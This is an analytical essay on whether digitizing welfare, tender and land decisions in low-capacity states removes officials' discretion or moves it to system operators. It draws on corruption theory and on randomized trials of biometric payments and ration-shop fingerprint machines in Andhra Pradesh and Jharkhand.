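# Does digitizing state decisions in low-capacity countries remove official discretion or move it to other people?

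## Official discretion and what changes when a decision is digitized

Governments leave many decisions to minor officials. A clerk decides whether an applicant is poor, an engineer decides whether a road meets the contract, and a registrar decides whether to record a land sale this week or next year. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their everyday choices add up to the policy citizens actually get. Since the 1960s governments have been passing these choices to computers, at first to cope with the volume of cases, and in poorer countries partly to stop officials from bending decisions for money or favor. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied this change in Dutch student grants and traffic fines and concluded that much of the case officers' power had moved to the designers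 who turned the law into software.

The Dutch finding may or may not apply to low-capacity states, which often lack the staff, records, money or enforcement to carry out their own rules. The Netherlands has courts that hear citizens' appeals cheaply and a civil service that mostly follows the law. In a low-capacity state, local officials have more room to bend decisions, so digitizing those decisions can remove more discretion from them. Fewer people are also available to watch whoever runs the computer system.

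### Removal and relocation

Discretion here means the range of outcomes a person can choose in a case without breaking an enforced rule or getting caught. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for choices the law leaves open. The wider sense suits weak states better. A shopkeeper has no legal right to keep two kilos of a widow's rice, but he can choose whether to hand them over if nobody checks his scale or punishes short weight.

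Digitizing a decision removes discretion if one person loses some and no one else gains any. If someone else does gain discretion, such as a supervisor, programmer, contractor or minister, then digitizing has moved it. That person is often a system operator, meaning anyone who can change a system's code, settings, data or access rights.

Theft at the shop could fall whether discretion has been removed or has moved to other people. To tell which, a researcher has to find out who else can now delete a household, reopen a closed month or change a setting, and whether anybody reviews those actions. The researcher also has to check whether households with the same entitlement still get different treatment. If they do, and the differences follow the district office or the login that processed the file, discretion has moved. If the differences shrink and no new person accounts for what is left,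 removal is the better reading. Evidence about access rights matters as well as evidence about results, because a power nobody has used yet is still discretion but will not show up in any outcome.

Digitization may also leave front-line discretion intact. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) argue in *Automated Discretion* that discretion has shifted to programmers and data analysts, but they also report research by Jorna and Wagenaar that found front-line staff still made interpretations and choices, which the computer hid from managers.

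### One ration, five points of control

India's Public Distribution System supplies cheap or free grain to about 800 million people. Each household has a ration card, and a licensed private shopkeeper, called the dealer, receives grain for the cards attached to his shop. Because grain sells for more on the open market, the dealer can profit by selling what he does not hand over. If a household is entitled to 20 kg a month, there are five points at which people can interfere with the decision to give it that amount.

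Someone first has to put the household on the list. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution's *Corruption in Public Distribution System* (2024), an answer to members of parliament, assigns this job to the state governments, which also issue the cards and license and supervise the shops. An official can leave out an entitled family, add an unentitled one, or keep a ghost beneficiary, a name that belongs to no living, entitled person and lets someone else draw the grain. India's National Council of Applied Economic Research, NCAER (2022), found that political connections and caste sometimes influenced who qualified. The central government can also affect who stays on the list. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reported a plan under which holders would have three months to reactivate their cards through an electronic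 identity check. Whatever share of those cards is obsolete, the officials who define "inactive" affect far more households than any village clerk could.

The next step is recording what the household took. When registers were on paper, people signed for, say, 25 kg, and the dealer could bully them into accepting less, as Deccan Herald described. This is quantity fraud, in which a real recipient gets less than the record shows. It continued after electronic machines were introduced. Scroll reported that some dealers registered the full ration on the device after the cardholder's fingerprint had matched, but gave out only part of it.

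People far from the shop can intervene in a third place, the rule itself. They set how many kilos each person gets and which households count as poor. They also decide what happens when a fingerprint does not match, including whether a manual override allows the person to be served anyway.

Next, the dealer has to carry out the rule. He opens the shop or keeps it shut, and he works the scale. His hold over cardholders is strongest when they have nowhere else to go. According to Business Today's *ATM for ration?* (2026), they no longer have to depend on a single shop for the whole monthly quota. This could reduce the dealer's discretion without increasing anyone else's where a second shop is within walking distance, but many villages will not have one.

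The last step is the complaint. Officials who hear it may be reluctant to find fault with a dealer if their own office licenses and supervises him. Scroll reported that cardholders from Kainuwa village told a public hearing, organized by a local civil society network, that they had given their fingerprints for two months' rations but never received them.

A fingerprint reader performs authentication, which means it checks that the person present is the one on record. In India the record is Aadhaar, a national identity number that the government ties to each resident's fingerprints and iris scans. The reader affects the list, because an invented person has no fingerprint to scan, and one part of the record, the fact that somebody from the household came. It does not affect the number of kilos that the dealer enters, the rule, the scale or the complaint. Ideas for India's *Aadhaar Bill and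 government benefits* called the technology "powerless against quantity fraud", which seems right on this narrow point, though a scale wired to the machine might help. The ministry's answer of 2024 put the share of grain distributed through Aadhaar authentication at about 98 percent and presented this as "ensuring rightful targeting". The figure does not show that the targeting is right, because a prosperous family that should never have had a card will still pass the fingerprint check every month.

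The biometric reader also brings in people who were not involved before. In *Aadhaar*, Khera (2019) lists three new hurdles for the household: getting a number, linking it to the ration card, and having biometrics matched at the shop. These steps depend on enrolment agents, data-entry clerks and whoever keeps the servers running. Khera objects that no one asked why these people would be more honest than the existing intermediaries. The objection is fair, since the government told parliament that it had blacklisted 49,000 enrolment agencies for malpractice.

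The same five points exist in a public tender, where an agency invites firms to bid for a contract, and in a change of land ownership, where an office has to enter the buyer or heir in its register.

| Point of control | Public tender | Change of land ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the list | Which firms may bid and which the agency has barred | Whom the register names as the present owner, and which heirs it omits |
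| What the record shows | The cost estimate, the time each bid arrived and its price | The boundaries, the area, the date and price of the sale |
| How the rule reads | Technical requirements, which may fit only one firm | Which papers prove a sale, and what counts as a dispute that blocks it |
| Whether anyone carries it out | Opening the bids, awarding the contract, inspecting the work, paying | Whether the clerk makes the entry, and how long he takes |
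| Who hears complaints | Often the purchasing agency first, then a review board or court | A senior land officer, then a court |

An online bidding portal limits discretion in a tender in roughly the way the fingerprint reader does for a ration. It fixes the record of when each bid came in and at what price, but the engineer who wrote the specification and the inspector who accepts the finished road keep their discretion. Similarly, a computerized land register can block a backdated entry, but it doesn't establish whether the seller owned the field.

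### Recording, applying a rule, predicting

The arguments about discretion depend on how much of a decision a computer takes over. At the lowest level, the computer records what people decided. At a higher level, it applies a written rule to the facts to produce the decision. At the highest level, it predicts or assesses something that no written rule settles, such as whether a claim is likely to be fraudulent.

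In the Dutch student grant system, computers went from recording decisions to making them. According to Bovens and Zouridis, officials under the paper system estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and gave women smaller grants on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. From the mid-1960s, computers stored the files and printed the letters. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, and after a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone unless the student objected. Officials could no longer count a car against a student. But the law was vague in places, so the people who coded it had to choose what it meant. An administrative court rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses,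 a correction that depended on students being able to reach a court.

This kind of automation can handle most of an agency's cases. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014, and about 90 percent of some 11 million yearly tax returns. The software did arithmetic with data from other agencies, yet even in-house IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the old code around them. Ministers and senior managers formally approve every change, but their approval may do little to constrain anyone if nobody can state the rule.

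Replacing fixed rules with prediction gives discretion to analysts. The Dutch tax administration selected suspicious returns using fraud-risk rules that staff had defined in advance, and it announced that data analysis would replace those rules. Under such a system, an analyst chooses which past cases to learn from, which traits to use, and how high a score sends a file to an investigator. Citizens have no written rule to check the result against. A proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as its roof, toilet and livestock, combines prediction with a fixed rule. Analysts derive the weights from survey data, and clerks then apply them without changing them. India's ration machines mostly record and apply a rule, but their fingerprint matching is a statistical comparison with a threshold that somebody set.

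### Leakage and the two kinds of error

Leakage is the value a government pays out minus the value the intended recipients report receiving. An exclusion error occurs when an entitled person is denied a benefit. An inclusion error occurs when a benefit goes to someone not entitled to it, including through theft.

Suppose a shop has 100 cardholders, each allotted 20 kg of grain, so the government sends 2,000 kg. Five of the cards are ghosts, and the dealer keeps their grain. Five belong to families who are too well off to qualify but collect their full ration. The other ninety belong to entitled households. The dealer gives ten of these nothing and the other eighty 17.5 kg each, or 1,400 kg in total. Leakage is 600 kg, or 30 percent: 100 kg through ghost cards, 100 kg to the well-off families, 200 kg withheld from the ten households and 200 kg of short weight. There are ten inclusion errors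 and ten exclusion errors among the cardholders. If another twenty entitled households in the village never got a card, the true exclusion rate is 30 out of 110, about 27 percent, and a survey of cardholders alone will miss most of the excluded households.

A working fingerprint reader would expose the ghosts and, if the records are honest, the ten households that got nothing. Together they account for 300 kg of the 600. But as long as the government sends grain by the number of cards, the dealer still receives 2,000 kg and leakage stays the same. To save the grain, the government also needs reconciliation, which means cutting the next delivery to a shop by the stock its digital records show it still holds. Jean Drèze and colleagues, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, point out that a dealer might respond by taking 5 kg from a customer who used to get her full ration.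 In the example, the government cuts the delivery to 1,700 kg and the dealer raises what he takes from each of the eighty households from 2.5 to 5 kg. They now receive 1,200 kg. Leakage has fallen from 600 kg to 500 and the government has saved 300 kg, but 200 kg of that saving came from people entitled to the grain.

Leakage can fall without anyone receiving more food. If an official strikes the ten turned-away households off the list, the government sends 1,800 kg, the remaining households still receive 1,400 kg, and leakage drops to 400 kg. A leakage figure is therefore close to useless for judging whether a reform worked unless it is reported with an exclusion figure.

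Real errors can be much larger than those in the example. NCAER found exclusion errors from 2 percent of eligible households in Chhattisgarh to 71 percent in Assam, and inclusion errors from 18 percent of households that should have been ineligible in Bihar to 47 percent in West Bengal. Leakage is harder to measure because analysts disagree about which grain to count as sent. The ministry rejected an estimate that 28 percent of grain never reached beneficiaries in 2022–23, saying the estimate treated everything the states lifted from central depots as meant for cardholders, including reserves, stock in transit and grain for other welfare schemes. The objection is self-interested but has some merit. *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System* faults an earlier estimate, by Gulati and Saini, partly because it counted grain for other schemes as sent, while the household survey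 used to measure what was received left that grain out.

### What each kind of study can show

A fall in leakage does not reveal its own cause, and the main research methods differ in how far they can supply it.

In a randomized trial, a lottery decides which places get the system first, so later differences between them come from the system or from chance. Andhra Pradesh let researchers do this with biometric payment cards across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people (VoxDev, *Smartcards for smarter payments*, 2017). A lottery supports such conclusions only about what it assigned. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, combine a randomized test of fingerprint checks with a non-randomized study of reconciliation. In their Ideas for India reply to Drèze and colleagues, also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, they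 concede that their summaries should have made clear which result came from which method. A trial that surveys only beneficiaries will also reveal little about who gained control in the state capital.

A staggered-rollout study compares changes in places that adopt a system early with changes in places that adopt it later. It can cover whole countries and many years. The comparison is misleading if officials chose the early places because things were already improving there.

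Household surveys show what people received and who went without, including people missing from official records. On their own, surveys cannot show what would have happened without the system, and respondents rarely know whether a dealer, a clerk or a server stopped their grain.

Data-forensic studies search official records for patterns that honest work would rarely produce. The Wire reported one from the state of Jharkhand, where every district's closing grain balance was zero every month, although dealers usually had stock. Such a pattern can lead an investigator to the office that keeps the figures, which household surveys almost never do. It does not prove intent, and these studies cannot detect theft that leaves the numbers looking normal.

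## What theory predicts about rules, corruption and control

### Who holds the information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more about the case and their interests do not conflict too much, she does better to approve whatever he proposes. The subordinate then has real authority, even though an organization chart would show the superior as the decision-maker.

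In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows the answer, she picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate knows it, his favorite goes ahead, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a district food officer understands 10 percent of the files on her desk and her clerk understands 80 percent. The clerk's choice prevails in 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, of cases. If a database then lets the officer understand half the files, the clerk has less reason to study them, because he works only until the cost of learning a little more equals (1 − E)b, where b is his private gain from getting his way. If he now understands only 60 percent of the files, his choice prevails in 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of cases.

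But the officer learns from a database only if she has time to read it. In the model, a superior with more subordinates learns less about each of them, and a superior in a hurry approves proposals after a cursory look. Digitizing the files would then give real authority to whoever can extract the data and present it to her, perhaps the contractor who built the system. That seems the more likely outcome in a low-capacity state, where supervisors are few.

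This model is about choices where nobody knows the right answer at the start, such as which applicants are poorest. Somebody has to make such a choice, so in the model discretion can move but can hardly disappear. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with problems like embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes the subordinate behave better. So digital checks have a fair chance of removing officials' discretion to steal grain, but will tend to move discretion over who deserves it to other people.

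Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but this can understate superiors' control, because a clerk who expects a refusal may stop proposing things. They also suggest finding out whose favor people seek. If ration dealers stop bringing gifts to the local inspector and start bringing them to the data-entry office, real authority has probably moved there.

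### Bribes that both sides want

Whether a corrupt scheme survives a new control depends partly on who has a reason to complain. *Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) distinguishes corruption without theft from corruption with theft. Suppose a trading license costs 100 rupees. In corruption without theft, the clerk charges 150, pays 100 to the treasury and keeps 50. The trader loses 50 and so has a reason to complain. In corruption with theft, the clerk charges 60, issues the license and pays the treasury nothing. The trader saves 40, the clerk makes 60 and the treasury loses 100. Neither the trader nor the clerk will report it, and rival traders who pay the full fee are at a disadvantage until they find a clerk who offers the same deal.

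An online payment system makes it hard to pocket the fee, but the trader still wants to pay less than the full amount, and the clerk still wants a share of the saving. They will look for an entry that the system does not check. If the fee depends on the size of the business, the clerk can record a warehouse as a kiosk. At Madagascar's main port, people manipulated the computer program meant to assign customs inspectors at random. Digitization should therefore work better against extortion, where the victim will help to expose the official, than against collusion. The victim's help achieves little, however, if complaints go to the official's friends.

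The number of people who can block a transaction also affects how much citizens pay in bribes. Suppose twelve traders want a permit, and every extra 1,000 rupees in bribes drives one of them away. An office with sole control collects the most by charging 6,000 rupees, which six traders pay, for a total of 36,000. If two offices must both approve and each sets its own bribe, each charges 4,000, because neither considers the bribes the other loses when traders are driven away. Traders now pay 8,000, only four of them apply, and the offices together collect 32,000. If a database administrator must also activate the file, the total bribe rises to 9,000 and only three traders apply. A digital system that adds an approval without abolishing an old one can therefore make corruption worse for citizens and less profitable for officials. This is part of why Shleifer and Vishny expect the worst corruption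 under weak governments that do not control their own agencies.

If several offices can each issue the same permit, they undercut one another and the bribe falls toward zero, unless they collude. Letting cardholders collect rations at any shop relies on the same logic.

Aidt's 2003 survey of corruption theory lists three conditions for corruption: officials with discretionary power, something valuable to extract, and institutions too weak to deter them. A fingerprint reader mainly affects officials' discretion and leaves the profit from diverting grain unchanged.

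### From the counter to the system

While the officials in these economic models want money, those in Lipsky (1980), *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, mostly have too much work. They are supposed to respond to each person's circumstances but have to process people in bulk, so they invent routines for deciding who waits and whose form counts as incomplete. Lipsky observes that these routines can favor some clients over others whatever the regulations say. If a computer system doesn't shorten the queue, honest officials have the same reason to take shortcuts as before. For example, a clerk who has to correct 300 mismatched names by Friday will probably start with the people who brought the right papers and can read the form.

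Bovens and Zouridis describe how discretion can move away from the officials who deal with the public. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles the case and the computer stores it. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through a program that structures the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles routine cases, and the important staff are the people who design the system and link it to other databases.

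Dutch speeding fines became largely automatic after 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. Under the new system, a camera photographs the license plate, a computer sends the fine, and an official looks at the case only if the driver appeals. Roadside officers can therefore no longer waive these fines in return for cash. But the new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing the fine for a driver who showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing.

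Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that decide thousands of cases under a legal framework. They expect the change to come most easily where the agency is centralized and the law has an if/then form. India's ration system meets these conditions only in part. The list of cardholders and the monthly allotment could become system-level decisions, but people must still weigh out the rice in more than 527,000 separate shops.

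Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that front-line officials in legally complex work can also keep some discretion by adjusting the information they enter to get the result they want. They cite research on Dutch inspectors who protected their room for judgment after enforcement went digital. They also think IT engineers have gained discretion since 2000, because small teams now propose a stream of minor applications and links for managers to approve.

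Reviewers disagree about whether digitization reduces front-line discretion overall. Busch and Henriksen (2018), in *Digital Discretion*, conclude that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, contrasts this "curtailment thesis" with an "enablement thesis", which holds that technology gives front-line workers and citizens new resources. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review across several sectors, suggests that the result depends on how an agency made its decisions before automation. This is plausible, so Dutch results may not apply to an office where the old records were unreliable and where data entry and exceptions may be most of the job. A land registrar who cannot change the rule that names must match can still misspell a name and then demand a bribe to correct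 it.

### Information that no record contains

Discretion also has uses. A village official may know that a widow's sons have stopped sending money, or that a family that looks poor owns a truck registered in a cousin's name. Economists call this soft information, because the official cannot easily prove it to anyone else. Muralidharan and colleagues cite older work warning that controls on corruption slow decisions and stop officials from using what they know. They also report that in Jharkhand, before the fingerprint readers, neighbors or friends sometimes collected a household's grain, which must have helped people who could not walk to the shop. The same informality let some dealers keep their customers' ration cards.

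A formula that replaces the official should therefore lose some accuracy. Suppose a formula puts 20 of 100 applicants in the wrong group. An official who knows the village gets 5 wrong through ignorance and others through bribes and favoritism. He makes fewer errors than the formula as long as bribes and favoritism add fewer than 15. Theory can't settle in advance how good officials' judgment is, but field experiments have tried to measure it.

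The comparison may also change over time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who cannot act on what he learns will learn less. If his aims differ enough from his superior's, he will also keep information to himself, since sharing it makes it easier for her to overrule him. A formula that looks accurate while officials visit households and report candidly could become less accurate once they stop.

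Tight control can waste money even when nobody steals. Banerjee, Mullainathan and Hanna (2012), in *Corruption*, discuss Italian purchasing officers who could buy from a central supplier's list. The officers who switched to the list were those who had been paying the highest prices, which is surprising if high prices are a sign of dishonesty. They tended to work in closely monitored central bureaucracies. One explanation is that they feared prosecution, and a purchase from the official supplier needed no justification. Banerjee and colleagues argue for studying corruption together with red tape and the quality of the service. By the same reasoning, digitization could reduce bribes but increase mistakes in cases that the records describe badly.

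### The ration dealer's choices

These arguments can be tested on the earlier example of a shop with 100 cards. The shop receives 2,000 kg a month, 20 kg for each card, and the dealer keeps 500 kg. He takes 100 kg from the five ghost cards, 200 kg by turning away ten entitled households, and 200 kg by giving eighty others 2.5 kg less than they are due. If he clears 20 rupees a kilo, he makes 10,000 rupees a month.

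Muralidharan and colleagues model this kind of shop with two quantities, γ and b. γ is the share of cards that no one wants or is able to use, including ghost cards, and b is the average share of the ration that the other cardholders get from the dealer. The dealer keeps γ + (1 − γ)(1 − b) of the ration per card. Here γ is 0.05 and b is 1,500 kg out of 1,900, or about 0.79, so he keeps a quarter.

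Authentication alone stops none of this theft, because the deliveries stay the same. The dealer may even gain, because if the authentication machine fails to recognize four of his regular customers and the rules provide no manual override, he can keep another 70 kg and blame it on the machine.

Reconciliation changes the dealer's incentives, because next month's grain for each card depends on a fingerprint scan this month. He stops receiving grain for ghost cards, provided that no living person's identity is attached to them. This condition matters because about 60 percent of the ghost cards in the Jharkhand sample had an identity number linked to them. The dealer also loses the grain of the ten households he turned away.

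The dealer can still hand over less than the customer signs for. A customer who receives 17.5 kg could insist on signing for 17.5, but then the government would send only 17.5 kg for her next month, and the dealer could take his cut from that. The government can punish the dealer only by sending him less, which punishes her too, so both are better off if she signs for 20. She gains some leverage because the dealer now needs her fingerprint, and a confident customer might use it to get 19 kg. Others will get the same as before or less.

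With the ghosts and the ten households gone, the dealer is down to 200 kg, or 4,000 rupees. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that dealers often pay bribes for their licenses and may have borrowed to do so. If this dealer must repay 6,000 rupees a month, he needs another 100 kg. He can invite the ten households back and give each of them 10 kg in return for a signature for 20, which leaves them better off than when they got nothing. Or he can take 3.75 kg instead of 2.5 from each of the eighty. If the ten have no identity number linked to their cards, they cannot sign, so he can only take more from the eighty.

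In the model, the dealer did not take 3.75 kg from the start because he wanted to avoid quarrels with his customers. As his income falls, the extra money becomes worth the quarrel. A dealer who loses income therefore passes the loss on to customers only if he had been taking less than he could. He can't take more if he was already taking as much as they would tolerate, or if they can go to another shop.

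Deliveries also depend on when reconciliation begins. Jharkhand's official formula set each delivery at the current month's entitlements, plus the previous month's uncollected ones, minus the stock the shop should still have had. In the example, recorded stock grows by 300 kg a month, all of it grain the dealer has already sold. If reconciliation begins after three months, he receives 2,000 + 300 − 900, or 1,400 kg. The families he serves currently get 1,500 kg, so he could not maintain their rations even if he stopped stealing that day. If reconciliation begins after eight months, the delivery is zero.

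Whoever can change the recorded stock therefore has great power over the shop. Deleting 900 kg from the record brings the dealer grain worth up to 18,000 rupees to him, and his customers may benefit too, so nobody in the village would object. This is the kind of collusion Shleifer and Vishny describe, with an official the customers never see. In Jharkhand, recorded stocks fell much faster than deliveries and sales could explain, starting two months before reconciliation, and Muralidharan and colleagues found no explanation. If someone was adjusting the balances, whether to help dealers and their customers or in return for bribes, discretion had moved to that person.

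### What to look for

Exclusion can increase when discretion is removed as well as when it moves to other people. For example, a laborer whose worn fingertips fail a fingerprint check goes without grain if there is no manual override and nobody can bend the rule. The pattern of exclusion is therefore better evidence of whether discretion has moved than the amount.

| Outcome | If digitization removes discretion | If digitization relocates discretion |
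|---|---|---|
| Prices | What citizens pay, and what the state pays its suppliers, move toward the official or competitive price, with smaller differences between offices | Overcharging falls at the counter, but differences reappear by contractor, supervisor or login |
| Bribes | The total falls, and so does the bribe for a dealer's license or an official's post | People pay someone else, for corrections, access or approvals, and the total can rise if the system adds an approval |
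| Exclusion | It may rise or fall, but people with the same entitlement and the same records get the same answer | It depends on who handles the file and whether the person can reach someone able to correct it |
| Who profits | The treasury, recipients or honest bidders, with no new group taking a cut | System operators, senior officials, or the dealers and firms close to them |

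## Randomized trials of biometric payments and rations in India

In the model of the ration dealer, a fingerprint check saves nothing as long as the government keeps sending grain according to the number of cards. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar could test this in Jharkhand because the state chose by lottery which sub-districts got fingerprint machines first. They had already run a similar trial on cash payments in Andhra Pradesh, where less money went missing and recipients were better off on most of what they measured. In Jharkhand, the machines alone did not reduce theft. When the government used the machines' records to cut deliveries, theft fell, but so did the amount of food people received.

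### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The Andhra Pradesh trial covered India's national employment scheme and social security pensions. The employment scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The pensions paid 200 rupees a month, or 500 for disability, mostly to poor people who were old, widowed or disabled.

Under the old wage system, a local official called the Field Assistant wrote down who had worked and how much. The sub-district office typed up his sheets, and the money went to the workers' post-office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, left their passbooks with the Field Assistant, who withdrew cash in bulk and handed it out in the village. He therefore controlled both the record and the money. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, give the example of a worker who has earned 100 rupees. The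 Field Assistant might report 150 and pay her 90, keeping 60. He could also report work by people who had done none, whom the researchers call quasi-ghosts, and draw wages in their names without their knowledge.

Smartcards changed both who paid out the money and how recipients proved their identity. The state hired banks, the banks hired technology firms, and the firms hired local agents, ideally women living in the villages they served, to hand out the cash. The banks and firms shared a 2 percent commission. A recipient put her card into the agent's machine, which scanned one of her ten fingers, chosen at random, checked it against the card and printed a receipt. A village switched to Smartcards once 40 percent of its recipients had enrolled and received cards. From then on, the agent also paid all recipients without cards and recorded those payments on paper.

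The trial took place in eight districts where the state had replaced the first banks because they made so little progress. The state had already solved the main technical problems in other districts, so the trial tested a fairly mature system. The lottery put 112 sub-districts in an early group and 45 in a late group that had to wait more than two years. In 2012 the researchers interviewed about 8,100 households and compared their answers with the official payment records. At that time, about half of payments in the early sub-districts were going to people with cards, so the results reflect a partial rollout.

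Workers in the early sub-districts got their wages 6 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment. The average wait for wages in the late group was 34 days, although the law allows 14. Reported earnings from the employment scheme were 35 rupees a week higher in the early group, or 24 percent. The government paid out about the same in both groups, so the gain probably came from money that officials had been taking. Estimated leakage in the scheme was 30.7 percent in the late sub-districts and 18 percent in the early ones, a reduction of 41 percent. Pension leakage, which was low to begin with, fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 47 percent.

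The 41 percent figure is less certain than the fall itself. Households with job cards had about 1.9 each, so the official payments on a single card understated what the government had paid the family, and families seemed to receive more than the government had sent. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the official payments, but this also scaled up the noise. If Smartcards had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 11 times in 100. Two other results don't need the correction and point in the same direction. In the late group, 26 percent of the job cards with official payments belonged to real households that reported receiving nothing, and this share was 8.4 percentage points lower in the early group. On unannounced visits to worksites, the researchers counted 39 percent more workers in the early sub-districts, although this difference was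 not statistically significant.

The share of households that got work rose by 7 percentage points, from 42 percent, although some economists have worried that officials who can no longer steal from a program will stop running it. A Field Assistant could no longer draw wages on an enrolled worker's card without her knowledge, because she had to give her fingerprint in person. Officials told the researchers that budget caps kept them from claiming for more work to make up the loss. The researchers think the Field Assistant's best remaining choice was to give people real work and let them collect the pay. He ran no other program to turn to instead, and the job was still worth having because leakage remained at 18 percent.

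The researchers also found no group that had lost. They ranked households in the early and late sub-districts from worst to best on each main outcome, and the early group did at least as well at every rank. Particular people could still have lost, because this comparison would not show one widow falling to the bottom while another rose from it. Among recipients who had a card or had enrolled for one, 90 percent in the employment scheme and 93 percent of pensioners preferred the new system. The researchers did not ask people who had tried to enroll and failed.

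### Which part of the reform did what

Some villages in the early sub-districts had not yet switched to the new system, and some people in the villages that had switched had no card. Muralidharan and colleagues used this incomplete rollout to separate the effects of the new payment organization from those of the fingerprints. In the villages that had switched, people with and without cards both saved about 33 minutes per payment, so the faster payments seem to have come from the new organization. Employment-scheme leakage was 71 rupees a week lower among households with cards than in the late sub-districts, but no lower among their neighbors without cards, which suggests that the fingerprints reduced theft.

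The second conclusion needs more caution because cards were not assigned by lottery. The researchers also classified ghost households as having no card, so the group with cards had no ghosts by definition, while the late sub-districts still did. This probably makes fingerprints look more effective than they were. Pensions also fit the explanation less well. In villages that had not switched at all, pension leakage was 12 rupees a month lower than in the late sub-districts, the same difference as for pensioners who had cards.

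One outside check, Atanda's (2019) *Biometric Smartcards and payment disbursement*, reran the original code on the original data and reproduced the main results. It also found that the original researchers had coded some missing survey answers as zeros, which did not affect the results, and that a few people had cards in villages where no one should have had them. Rerunning the data can't show whether people told the interviewers the truth. The original researchers asked indirectly whether anyone had told respondents to lie about their work, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

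There is little sign that the new paying agents used their position to demand a cut. About 2 percent of workers in the late group paid a bribe to collect their wages, and the figure was no higher in the early group. Theft might have reappeared as bribes to get onto the pension list, but these were if anything less common in the early group. At the village level, the results look more like removal of discretion than relocation, although local officials did try to influence who got the paying jobs, so they must have thought the posts were worth controlling. Household interviews provide much less evidence about the banks and technology firms, which worked in pairs, each with a whole district to itself. The Field Assistant also kept some of his old discretion, because he still filled in the attendance sheets by hand.

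### Fingerprints at the ration shop in Jharkhand

Jharkhand was a harder place to try this, because it ranked 17th of 19 large states on an index of governance and had the highest rate of teacher absence in India in surveys in 2003 and 2010. The lottery covered 132 sub-districts. Ration machines went to 87 of them from August 2016 and to the other 45 in April and May 2017. The sample represented 15.1 million people in the ration system. After about six months, 91 percent of households in the first 87 sub-districts reported that their dealer was using the machine.

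Muralidharan and colleagues valued rations at the difference between the market price and the ration price. In early 2017 the government sent 579 rupees' worth per card each month to the late sub-districts, and households reported receiving 463. Most of the missing 20 percent was owed to the 15 percent of households that got nothing in a given month. At most 3 percent of cards belonged to ghosts, or invented people, so there were few for a biometric check to catch. Of the real families that never collected anything, only 1 percent said they did not need the food.

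On average the machines alone changed very little, as the dealer model predicts. The government kept sending the full amount. Leakage rose by 14 rupees per card, which could easily be chance, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 1.7 percent of the value sent. The cost to recipients of collecting their food, in time and money, rose by 17 percent, from about 41 rupees a month to 48, partly because wasted trips to the shop doubled. Households also seem to have lost some freedom to send whichever member could best be spared from work. The machines also cost the government 6 rupees per card per month.

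Households with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card lost much more than the average. When the dealer typed in a card number, the machine listed only the family members whose Aadhaar numbers the state had linked to the card. If a listed person's fingerprint failed three times, she could ask for a one-time password by text message. A family with no linked number had nobody on the list to try either method. Before the machines arrived, 23 percent of households had no linked number, and they were poorer and less educated than the rest. They lost 49 rupees a month, about an eighth of what similar households in the late sub-districts received, and their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points. The researchers found no larger losses where the mobile signal was weak, though many people had worried that the machines would fail there.

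Across all households, the share receiving nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate from this increase that authentication alone cut off nearly 300,000 people. However, the increase is only borderline statistically significant, and the estimate applies it to districts outside the trial.

Dealers seem to have anticipated the cuts in deliveries. Those in the early sub-districts reported 18 percent lower profits before the government had cut any deliveries, and they expected the bribe for a new shop license to fall by 72 percent, from about 80,000 rupees. We would expect a smaller bribe if dealers were losing discretion and the officials who license them were not gaining any. But only about a third of the dealers answered the question about bribes, and their answers were guesses about the future.

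### When the government cut deliveries

In July 2017 Jharkhand began reconciliation for rice and wheat in every sub-district at once. The state held each dealer accountable for all the undistributed grain on record since his machine arrived. This averaged 7,715 kg for early shops, which had used their machines for eleven months, and 3,346 kg for late shops, which had used theirs for two. The government expected dealers to serve their customers from this stock, though they had presumably sold much of it already.

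| Effect of reconciliation on rice and wheat | Late sub-districts | Early sub-districts |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value sent per card, first month | 92 rupees (19%) | 182 rupees (37%) |
| Fall in value received per card, first month | 20 rupees | 62 rupees |
| Share of the cut that fell on recipients, first month | 22% | 34% |
| Share of the cut that fell on recipients, four-month average | 34% | 49% |
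| Increase in the share of recipients getting nothing, first month | 4.3 points | 13 points |

Reconciliation began everywhere at the same time, so the percentages for each group depend on comparing what happened with the earlier trend, which is weaker evidence than a lottery. Still, deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the government did not reconcile, showed no similar drop. The evidence for the difference between the two columns is stronger because the lottery had decided how long each shop would have its machine.

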